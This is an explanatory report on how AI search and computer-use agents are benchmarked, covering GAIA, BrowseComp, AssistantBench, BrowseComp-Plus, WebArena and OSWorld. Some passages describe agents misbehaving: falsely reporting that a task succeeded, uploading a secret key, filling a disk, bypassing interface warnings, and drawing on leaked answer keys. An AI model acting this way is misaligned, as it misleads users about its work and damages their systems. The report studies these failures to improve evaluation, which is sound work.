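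Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. Most of the others stopped after Anthropic's API returned an unexpected error code. This error affected the Claude models, almost always in the two scaffolds with planners. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, excluding the attempts with that error.

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
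| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest effect was 28 points, for Opus 4.7, or 14 points if the attempts with the API error count as wrong. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points.

Starace expected scaffolds to matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It was not true at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. He also predicted that planning first would help with questions about attached files, but it did not.

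ReAct had a web browser, while the two scaffolds with planners had the same search tool and text editor, so any comparison with ReAct reflects differences in tools as well as in the loop. Opus 4.7 scored within about a point in both planner scaffolds, so better tools may explain much of its 28-point gain. The loop alone still made a difference for other models. Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with planner–actor–rater, and Haiku scored 26 points lower.

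Comparing published scores from different scaffolds is therefore risky. When both models used ReAct, GPT-5.5 scored 24 points higher than Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.4% with planner–actor–rater, close to GPT-5.5's 76.4% with ReAct, so a reader who saw only those two scores would think the models were about equal. The top-scoring model also changes from column to column, although Opus 4.7's lead in the middle column disappears if attempts with API errors count as wrong.

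The choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two scaffolds, and estimated that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. The models went from very small to flagship, which widens the range between them. The average scaffold effect was nearly 9 points, which can still change the order of strong models.

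NIS-Agent's validation score rose from 67.88% to 81.21%, a gain of 22 questions, when its developers replaced GPT-4.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and changed nothing else. Only one of those questions was at Level 1, while 14 were at Level 2 and 7 at Level 3.

### Accuracy and cost

Princeton's leaderboard gives the cost of running an agent on all 165 validation questions. These rows are from January 2026. The last column divides the total cost by the number of correct answers. "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model is allowed to do.

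| Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high | 64.85% | $665.89 | $6.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.24% | $122.49 | $1.16 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.18% | $73.26 | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36% | $4.97 | $0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 25.45% | $1,473.64 | $35.09 |

Opus 4 answered one more question correctly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost more than five times as much. Each row is a single run, so the extra question could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek V3 was very cheap but solved no Level 3 questions.

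The scaffold again makes a large difference. The first four rows use the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent. In another scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the same reasoning setting scored 35.76%, which is 28 points lower, for nearly the same price ($113.65).

Starace reports lower costs with newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the planner-then-executor scaffold cost $0.14 per correct answer at Level 1 and $0.23 at Level 2, while Sonnet 4.6 with planner–actor–rater cost $1.20 at Level 2. These figures exclude the expensive Level 3 questions, and Starace estimated them from token counts, not bills. The Gemini setup also had the best Level 2 score in the study, so the most accurate setup can be the cheapest.

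### Public answers

GAIA's validation answers are public, so models may have been trained on them. Developers can also adjust a scaffold until it does well on these particular questions. Hugging Face has closed its validation leaderboard, calling it "no longer informative".

Qi and colleagues made 378 altered versions of the validation questions to see whether agents could handle small changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scored 76.4% on the originals and 59.5% on the altered versions.

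This 17-point drop may come partly from errors in the new reference answers, which are less reliable than the old ones. They came from Co-Sight, another AI agent, and people checked only some of them. Co-Sight scores about 87% on the GAIA test set. If it was equally accurate on the altered questions and nobody corrected its mistakes, an agent that was right 76.4% of the time would match about 0.764 × 0.87 = 66% of the reference answers, so these errors could explain around 10 of the 17 points. Memorization may explain some of the rest, but the altered questions may also be harder.

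Starace argues that memorization can't account for most of the Level 1 scores, because they vary with the scaffold. This is weak evidence, since a scaffold can also affect whether a model submits a memorized answer or replaces it with something it found online.

The test set is safer because its answers are private. CustomGPT.ai says it also blocked its agent from GAIA's datasets and required it to use live tools before submitting an answer.

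### Outdated pages and wrong answers

*GAIA-Verified*, the July 2026 audit by Hugging Face user anivenu, found faults in 27 of the 165 validation questions (16.4%). The auditor corrected nine reference answers and removed the other 18 questions, leaving 147.

Most of the faults come from changes to the web or from how the question is worded. Figures in some databases have been recalculated, old records have been added, and some pages are gone, so some answers that were correct in 2023 no longer are. Other questions, read literally, have a different answer from the one the annotator recorded. Only a minority of the reference answers were plainly wrong from the start.

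GAIA's rules forbid articles such as "the" in answers, but two of the reference answers contain one. The grader doesn't ignore the article, so an agent that follows the rule gets no credit on those two questions.

A question can also be faulty because sources disagree. *OWL* describes one that names a 2015 paper, "Pie Menus or Linear Menus, Which Is Better?", and asks for the first paper by whichever author had published before. The annotator found the answer by clicking on the authors' names in a university's online archive. A different database may list an earlier paper, and an agent that uses it can give a defensible answer that GAIA marks wrong.

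The audit reflects one person's judgment, although the evidence for each decision is public. Other users had already disputed answers in the validation set in at least five discussion threads on Hugging Face.

### Is GAIA saturated?

In April 2026, 18 entries from systems built to top the GAIA leaderboard scored between 86.71% and 92.36% on the test set, a difference of 17 questions. The standard error of a 92% score is about 1.6 points, so the order of the top few entries is weak evidence of which is best.

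Ordinary agents still get many GAIA questions wrong. Starace's Level 2 scores ranged from under 25% to 86%, and even NIS-Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed nine of the 26 Level 3 questions in the validation set. These scores still distinguish between models and scaffolds, although 26 questions are too few to distinguish between similar ones.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining mistakes come from the agents or from the questions. An agent that answered every sound validation question correctly and missed all 27 faulty ones would score 83.6%. NIS-Agent came close, scoring 81.2% with 31 misses. It has nearly solved the benchmark if most of those misses are on faulty questions, but still has room to improve if most are on sound ones. The overall score is the same either way, so finding out would require comparing the agent's mistakes with the audit question by question.

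An agent can score above 83.6% by matching faulty reference answers. It may remember an old version of a page, find an archived copy, or read an ambiguous question the way the annotator did. It may also have seen the answer key. A match with a wrong reference answer is therefore a reason to check the agent's trajectory.

If 16.4% of the test set's questions were also faulty, an agent that solved only the sound ones would score about 84%. Many agents have scored higher, so either fewer of the questions are faulty or agents are matching some faulty answers. Outsiders can't check which, because the answers are private. CustomGPT.ai's remaining 20 mistakes could be due to faulty questions, its own limitations, or both.

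As agents improve, faulty tasks will probably account for a growing share of their mistakes. Shi and colleagues searched their 54 benchmarks for tasks that leading models usually failed, and their reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

### What researchers still use GAIA for

Papers from 2026 mostly use GAIA to compare agent designs. Feng and colleagues used all 165 validation questions to test a system in which a main agent delegates work to other agents, which can ask for different tools or instructions partway through. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* used 27 Level 1 questions and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, to test a statistical method for repeated runs.

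*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that a benchmark can remain useful after agents' accuracy levels off at a high score. Its example is CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The same tasks can still show differences in cost and reliability, or how much an agent's success depends on its scaffold. Starace's and Princeton's results provide some of this information for GAIA.

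Papers grade GAIA in different ways. Starace and Dastidar used the official grader, but *From Inertia to Objectivity* used a language model as the judge. Feng and colleagues combined answer matching with a check of meaning. A more lenient grader might accept an answer that fails only on format, so scores may not be comparable even on the same 165 questions.

Small differences between agent designs are also hard to detect. Qi and colleagues compared their agent, which writes a reusable program for each kind of task, with an ordinary agent that used the same model. Their agent scored 72.7% and the ordinary one 76.4%, a gap of six questions that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). *AgentBetta* (2026) used only 40 questions to compare its agent with Reflexion, an older method in which an agent learns from written notes on its mistakes. AgentBetta used 41% fewer tokens on the questions for which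 both had usable results. Its success rate was 27.2%, compared with 31.6% for Reflexion, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 15 points worse to 6 points better. Nearly half of Reflexion's 120 planned runs produced no usable score, so even the finding of lower token use is tentative.

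## How do later search benchmarks differ from GAIA?

A GAIA question usually includes a starting point for the search, such as the NASA picture and date in the astronaut question. The hard part is carrying out every step without a mistake. In several later benchmarks, agents still have to read the web and report what they found, but the search is much harder or the answer must be longer.

### BrowseComp

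OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that should not change over time. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), the question writers started with a fact and wrote a question that made it "hard to find but easy to verify", usually by combining several clues that each fit many candidates.

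Suppose a writer finds a local museum's page about an architect called Ilse Marwick and asks: "Which architect trained as a violinist, designed a public swimming pool that opened between 1958 and 1964 in a port of fewer than 20,000 people, and had a brother who played water polo at the Olympics?" Anyone who already has Marwick's name can check it in a few minutes with the museum's page and an Olympic team list, but an agent without the name has no obvious page to open first. If 2,000 pools fit the description, checking them all at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. Starting with the brother would be quicker, because the Olympic team lists are public and much shorter. GAIA questions often indicate which steps to take, but here the agent has to plan its own search.

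Working backwards has a weakness. The writer knows that Marwick fits every clue, but can't easily be sure that nobody else does.

To make sure each question was hard, the writers also checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five Google searches, and that GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Deep Research could not find it. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that they also revised any question another person could solve within ten minutes.

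People find these questions very hard. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that human trainers attempted 1,255 of them and solved 29.2% within two hours. Only 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer, or about 25% of the questions attempted. Some of the mismatches may be valid answers that the question writer had not thought of.

Human scores on such tests depend partly on how long people keep trying. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, people solved 9 of 60 questions and GPT-5.5 solved 26. In 44 cases, the person reached the half-hour limit. A model's lead over people therefore means less here than it would on GAIA, which people found fairly easy.

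Among the first models tested, GPT-4o scored close to zero even with browsing, o1 scored nearly 10% without it, and Deep Research scored 51.5%. GPT-4o and o1 scored low partly because OpenAI's question writers kept only questions that both models had failed. o1 still solved some of them, which suggests that one failed attempt doesn't prove a question is beyond a model.

The best scores passed 90% in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September announcement of that model, lists these results:

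| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

The standard error of a score near 91% on 1,266 questions is about 0.8 points, so BrowseComp no longer separates the top three. The search setup can affect scores as much as the differences between those three. OpenRouter (2026), a service that connects developers to many companies' models, tested four models with four search providers in August. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search, scored 89.0%.

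#### Do people ask questions like these?

The most common objection to BrowseComp is that its questions are unlike the ones people ask. Few people, for example, would try to identify an architect from her brother's water polo career. Real requests are usually shorter and vaguer, and they may have several good answers. OpenAI accepted part of this objection and compared BrowseComp to programming contests, which are an incomplete but useful test of a programmer. The comparison is fair within limits, because researching an obscure subject also requires persistence and abandoning bad leads.

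An agent can search well and still handle vague requests badly. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking* describes DiscoBench, a test whose questions contain ambiguities or factual errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8% on it. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, models' scores rose by 27 to 40 points. BrowseComp's writers avoided ambiguity in their questions, so a high score there shows that an agent can find something that the user has described exactly.

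### AssistantBench

Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) based *AssistantBench* on information people had needed to find. They asked 18 people for recent web searches that had taken at least a few minutes, and 35 professionals for similar tasks from their work. In one task, a visitor to New York wants an early-morning fitness class, so the agent has to find nearby gyms on a map and then read the timetable on each gym's website.

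The benchmark has 214 tasks, and 102 of them are variations on tasks that came from other people's real needs. Crowdworkers wrote these variations by changing details, such as the actor in a question about the best-rated Daniel Craig film on Netflix.

Questions based on everyday requests also need more maintenance. Their answers go out of date quickly, because gyms change their timetables and Netflix changes its catalogue. Yoran and colleagues added dates to some questions and dropped others whose answers were likely to change soon.

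#### Partial answers

Unlike GAIA, AssistantBench gives partial credit. For text, the grader uses F1, SQuAD's measure of shared words. For a number, it compares the agent's answer with the reference:

score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger number ÷ smaller number)).

Suppose a daycare center charges $1,200 a month. An answer of $1,500 is 1.25 times the correct price and scores 0.90, while $12,000 scores zero. An answer of $2,400 still scores 0.70, even though it is twice the correct price.

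Some tasks require a list of names and values, such as daycare centers and their fees. The grader scores the value given for each center and combines precision and recall, so the agent loses credit for leaving out a center or adding a wrong one.

#### Declining to answer

An agent that declines to answer gets zero, the same as for a completely wrong answer. To show the difference, Yoran and colleagues also report the answer rate (the share of tasks the agent answered) and precision (its average score on those tasks). Multiplying the two gives the overall accuracy. These are some of their 2024 results with GPT-4 Turbo, in percent:

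| System | Answer rate | Precision | Accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without web access | 89.5 | 24.8 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| SeeAct, an existing web agent | 15.5 | 26.3 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| SPA, the team's own web agent | 35.9 | 30.9 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| SPA, with the first model as a fallback | 91.7 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 9.9 |

The model without web access was twice as accurate as SPA because it guessed far more often. The best system used SPA's answer if there was one and otherwise let the model guess. The accuracy score therefore rewards guessing, which is bad for a user who may act on the answer. Precision is more useful to such a user if it is reported with the answer rate, since an agent could get perfect precision by answering only one easy question.

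*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind Princeton's leaderboard, later compared 12 models on only 33 of the tasks, so one task could change a model's score by three points.

### When a search finds the benchmark

An agent that searches the live web may find a copy of the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often this happened to three search agents from Perplexity. They used three benchmarks designed for models without web access: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source was a copy of it on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

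The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, they answered these questions more accurately than the rest, but the questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy on the affected ones fell by about 15%.

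Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is only about half a point (0.034 × 15). This matters when leading models are a point or two apart, but it can't explain most of what the agents gained from searching. The estimate covers only one website, and answers can also appear in papers, blogs and copies elsewhere. It also may not apply to other companies' agents, since those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

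In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers beyond Hugging Face. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks and used a language model to judge whether each page the agent read gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. These questions have been on exam-preparation sites and forums for years.

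Finding a leaked answer online doesn't always raise the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam set. It scored 99% with search, but could already answer 97% of the questions without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by at most 4% on the benchmarks they studied.

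Restricting an agent to trustworthy sites does not always prevent it from finding leaked answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, but it found them 78% of the time on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

### BrowseComp-Plus

Another remedy is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for 830 of BrowseComp's questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for web pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then marked the supporting passages and searched for more pages if the evidence was incomplete.

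The collection also needed misleading pages, or finding the right ones would have been too easy. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team saved the pages that Google returned. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of six supporting documents and 76 misleading ones per question.

#### Separating the retriever from the model

On the live web, an agent may do well because it has a good model or a good search engine. With a fixed collection of documents, researchers can change the retriever and keep the model the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an old keyword-matching method, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches vectors as retrieval-augmented generation does. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

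| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |

The better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and more than doubled Opus 4's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Opus 4 with BM25 but lower with the better one, so a comparison that used only one retriever would have been misleading.

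The model still matters a lot. With the same retriever, GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4.1 and made about 22 searches per question, compared with fewer than nine for GPT-4.1. When the team gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents instead of having it search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the evidence, because it either chose poor queries or stopped searching too soon.

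A fixed collection also helps researchers measure small changes to one model. *CAFE* (2026) tested a small Qwen model after successive stages of training, and the model's exact-match score rose from 4.4% to 7.7%. Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge answers, so their scores are not directly comparable with CAFE's.

#### What the fixed collection leaves out

An agent searching 100,195 saved texts doesn't have to deal with moved pages, sites that block it or recently changed information, as it would on the live web. It also doesn't have to use a map or a booking calendar, which it may need to do on the live web.

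The choice of questions may also favor some agents. Chen and colleagues dropped 124 questions because o3 did not supply usable evidence, 137 because they could not save all the pages, and 175 after the annotators' checks. An AI search agent, given the answer, could find the supporting pages for many of the remaining questions.

The collection is small too. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding about 9.7 million documents, which made it nearly 100 times larger, and concluded that the comparisons still held. The retrievers stayed in the same order, but the gap between them narrowed. For Qwen3-32B, the better retriever's advantage fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. The test also covered only two weak models, neither of which scored above 11%, so it provides little evidence of how well strong agents would do in a larger collection.

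### Answers the model already knows

A fixed collection can keep the answer key out of an agent's search results, but it can't prevent the model from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how models did on BrowseComp without tools. The best, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, a generous measure called pass@4. As with GAIA, a model may have learned the underlying facts in training without seeing the questions.

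The team then wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Each model scored between 14 and 36 points lower than it had on BrowseComp.

People who tried both sets solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those from BrowseComp, which suggests that the new questions were not harder. Prior knowledge is therefore a likely reason for much of the drop, although search engines may also cover recent, obscure pages less well. The models still ranked in a broadly similar order on the two benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.74, but DeepSeek V3.2 moved from last place among 11 models to sixth.

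LiveBrowseComp relies on new questions, so the team will have to keep replacing them as models learn the facts. By contrast, a researcher can repeat an experiment on BrowseComp-Plus years later, but newer models may answer more of its questions without searching.

### How do researchers grade a long report?

Many people use search agents to write reports several pages long, which exact match can't grade because two good reports may share hardly a sentence. *DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark of such tasks in ten fields. The tasks are anonymized, filtered and expanded versions of requests that people made to Perplexity's Deep Research. They are therefore probably more realistic than BrowseComp's puzzles, although they represent the users of only one product. The benchmark is meant to measure how accurate, complete and objective the reports are.

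The usual replacement for a reference answer is a rubric, a list of things a good report should do. A person or a language model checks the report against each item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends combining checks of three things:

- groundedness, meaning that the retrieved sources support the report's claims;
- coverage, meaning that the report includes the key facts;
- source quality, meaning that the agent used authoritative sources and not just the first ones it found.

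Suppose a user asks whether a company is a good takeover target. The rubric might require the report to give the company's revenue, its debts, its main competitors and a pending lawsuit. One report covers all but the lawsuit, and its sources support 18 of its 20 claims. If coverage and sourcing count equally, the report scores (0.75 + 0.90) ÷ 2, or 82.5%. But it fails if every item on the rubric is compulsory, and a buyer might well agree, since the lawsuit could ruin the deal. Choosing the items and their weights means judging what matters to the reader.

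#### Checking citations

Chen and colleagues scored citations as well as answers in BrowseComp-Plus. Annotators had labeled the documents that supported each answer, so the team could calculate precision (the share of an agent's citations that were labeled documents) and recall (the share of labeled documents that the agent cited). With the better retriever, GPT-5 had a precision of 83.4% and a recall of 62.3%. The figures for o3 were 91.8% and 56.2%, so it cited fewer irrelevant documents but missed more of the evidence.

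These scores measure whether an agent cited the right documents, not whether each document supports the sentence that cites it. A report could cite a company's accounts but copy the wrong figure from them. An agent may also lose credit for a sound source that the annotators missed. The open web has no complete list of good sources, so the grader has to open each cited page and compare it with the claim.

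#### Agreement with human graders

A language model can make these comparisons cheaply, but researchers need to know how often people would agree with its judgments. Anthropic advises frequently checking model-graded rubrics against expert judgment, because research quality is partly subjective.

Wang and colleagues compared their grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with human judgments on the narrower task of checking whether a retrieved page gave direct evidence for the answer to a medical question. On one benchmark, it found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed about 95% of the cases it flagged.

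Agreement between a model and experts is likely to be lower for a whole report than for a medical exam question, which has one answer to look for on the page. Two experts may disagree about whether a report is complete, in which case a model cannot match both of them.

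## How are agents tested on websites, desktops and code?

A search agent doesn't change the websites it visits, so a grader only needs to read its answer. An agent that cancels an order or edits a spreadsheet has to change its environment, and it may wrongly report that it succeeded. To test it, researchers need an environment they can reset, so that every trial starts from the same point. They also need an end-state check, in which the grader inspects the environment after the trial, for example by looking up the order in the shop's database.

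### How an end-state check works

WebArena, a 2023 benchmark, consists of working copies of common kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. Researchers run the copies on their own machines.

Suppose a customer of the shop tells an agent, "Cancel my most recent order that hasn't shipped yet." The database holds three orders for this customer.

| Order | Date | Status before | Status required afterwards |
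|---|---|---|---|
| 1038 | April 28 | Pending | Pending |
| 1041 | May 3 | Pending | Canceled |
| 1045 | May 9 | Shipped | Shipped |

A successful trial might go like this:

1. A script restores the database from a saved copy and logs the customer in.
2. The agent opens the order history and sees that the newest order, 1045, has already shipped.
3. It opens order 1041, clicks "Cancel order" and confirms in the box that pops up.
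4. It tells the customer that it has canceled order 1041, and stops.
5. The grader reads the three orders from the database and compares each status with the required one. They all match, so the agent passes.

The agent could have reached order 1041 by another route and still passed. If it had missed the confirmation box, it would have failed, even if it told the customer that the order was canceled. A grader that checked only that message would have passed the agent.

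The check has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change. If the grader checked only order 1041, an agent that canceled both pending orders would pass. But nobody can list everything an agent might damage. For example, this grader would miss an agent that also deleted the customer's saved address.

Resetting also matters because otherwise the next agent would find order 1041 already canceled. It might then follow the instruction correctly by canceling order 1038 and fail, while an agent that did nothing would pass.

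### From WebShop to OSWorld

WebShop (2022), the simulated shop on which Yao and colleagues tried ReAct, has 1.18 million real products but only one kind of task. The agent has to find and buy an item that fits a written request, such as one for a blue cotton shirt under $30. The grader compares the purchase with the requested features, options and price. It gives partial credit, but a trial counts as a success only if everything matches.

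WebArena added more kinds of sites and tasks. It has 812 tasks on five sites and grades them with scripts, according to a benchmark comparison in *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some tasks only require the agent to find information, while others require it to change something.

*OSWorld* (2024), by the University of Hong Kong research group XLANG Lab, gives the agent a whole computer to use. Its 369 tasks involve files, desktop programs and websites, and they run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can restore to a saved state. One script sets up each task, and another checks the result. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, notes that about 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because a program lacks the requested feature. The agent passes those tasks by saying that they can't be done.

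| | WebShop | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | One simulated shop | Five copied websites | A virtual computer |
| Tasks | 12,087 | 812 | 369 |
| Grader | Program that scores the purchase | Scripts for each task | Scripts for each task |
| People | 59% | 78% | 72% |
| Best agent at launch | 29% | 14% | 12% |
| Later score | 40% (ReAct, 2022) | 58% (January 2025) | 90% (July 2026) |

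The later WebArena score is for OpenAI's first computer-using agent and comes from gentic.news, an AI news site. The score is nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence of how well current agents perform.

In December 2025 the software company Simular (2025) announced that its agent had outperformed people on OSWorld, scoring 72.6% against their 72.36%. The difference amounts to less than one task. The agent made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists a single-attempt version of the agent at 66.0%.

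Agents have since scored well above the human score in single attempts. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed had scored 90.2%. The size of the lead is uncertain because the agents were tested on a corrected edition of OSWorld from July 2025, while the human score is for the original.

An end-state score doesn't show where a failed agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 OSWorld tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some of the difference may come from end-state checks accepting agents that reached the right result by another route. The subgoals are more useful for diagnosis, because an agent that clicks in the wrong place needs a different fix from one that types the wrong text.

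### OSWorld 2.0

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab published *OSWorld 2.0*, which has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 on the original.

In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes the task. If the records conflict, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a language model given only certain facts. The email service and the bank are among 31 websites that XLANG Lab copied or built for the benchmark.

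A pass-or-fail grade hides partial progress, as it does on GAIA, so XLANG Lab wrote an average of 27 checkpoints for each task and reports two scores:

- Full completion, which the paper calls binary completion, is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint.
- The partial score is the average credit for checkpoints passed. Checkpoints carry different weights, so an important amount may count for more than a name.

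Programs check most of the results. A language model grades the rest, such as whether an edited image looks right, and these account for 11.5% of the total score.

These are some of the launch results, with up to 500 steps per task. "Batched" means the model could send several actions at once.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
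| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $26 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |

Opus 4.8 scored about 83% on the original OSWorld, so it could already click, type and write code well enough for short tasks. XLANG Lab therefore looked for other reasons why it and the other models failed here. Agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaced an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old rule.

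Some failures came from slow reactions. An agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do and then acts. On a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up, the close button had moved by the time the agent clicked, though a person would have had little trouble closing it.

The lab also looked for damage that the main score might miss. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still in its files. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of free space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. In about a third of their trials, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for example by extracting data directly from a web page's internal state. Depending on the task, this may be a sensible shortcut, or it may skip a warning that the user would have wanted to see.

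### Do agents now complete 73% of these tasks?

Within months, companies were reporting scores of 60% to 73% on OSWorld 2.0. The tracking site Steel.dev lists these as partial scores, so they should be compared with the partial score of 54.8% at launch, not with 20.6%.

A partial score can be mistaken for the share of tasks an agent completes. In August 2026, Simular announced in *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) that its agent, Sai, had "achieved a 73% success rate". Further down, the company labeled the 73% as a partial score and gave a full-completion score of 28.25%, the share of tasks Sai finished. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, mistakenly took the 73% to mean that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

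The table below gives both scores. Snorkel AI's scores come from its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of December 5, 2026. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped develop the benchmark.

| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
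| Sai, August | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The choice of score can change which system looks better. Sai has a higher partial score than the lower of Opus 5's results, but it finished fewer tasks.

According to Steel.dev, OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score, covering only the tasks that can run offline. OpenAI reports that in its simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

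Full completion has roughly doubled since June, from 20.6% to 44.3%, although the tests were not identical. Simular's page links Opus 5's 77.7% to a later release, OSWorld 2.1, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. In a talk reported in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the benchmark's lead author, Mengqi Yuan, gave a different full-completion figure for Fable 5.1, above 45%. With 108 tasks, the standard error of a score near 44% is almost 5 percentage points, so these results don't establish which model is best.

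The two scores can also be combined to calculate how far agents got on the tasks they didn't finish. Every finished task has a partial score of 100%, so if Opus 5 finished 44.3% of tasks and had an average partial score of 77.7% across all tasks, it must have averaged (77.7 − 44.3) ÷ (100 − 44.3), or about 60%, on the rest. The same calculation gives 43% for Opus 4.8 in June, so agents are finishing more tasks and also getting further on the others.

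The value of partial progress depends on the task. An agent that completes 60% of a video edit may save someone an hour. But if an agent submits an expense claim with the wrong amount, the user has to find the mistake and withdraw the claim, which could take longer than filing it themselves. Partial scores help researchers compare agents that rarely finish, but full completion rates are more useful to people who want to hand over a whole task.

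### Why longer tasks are harder

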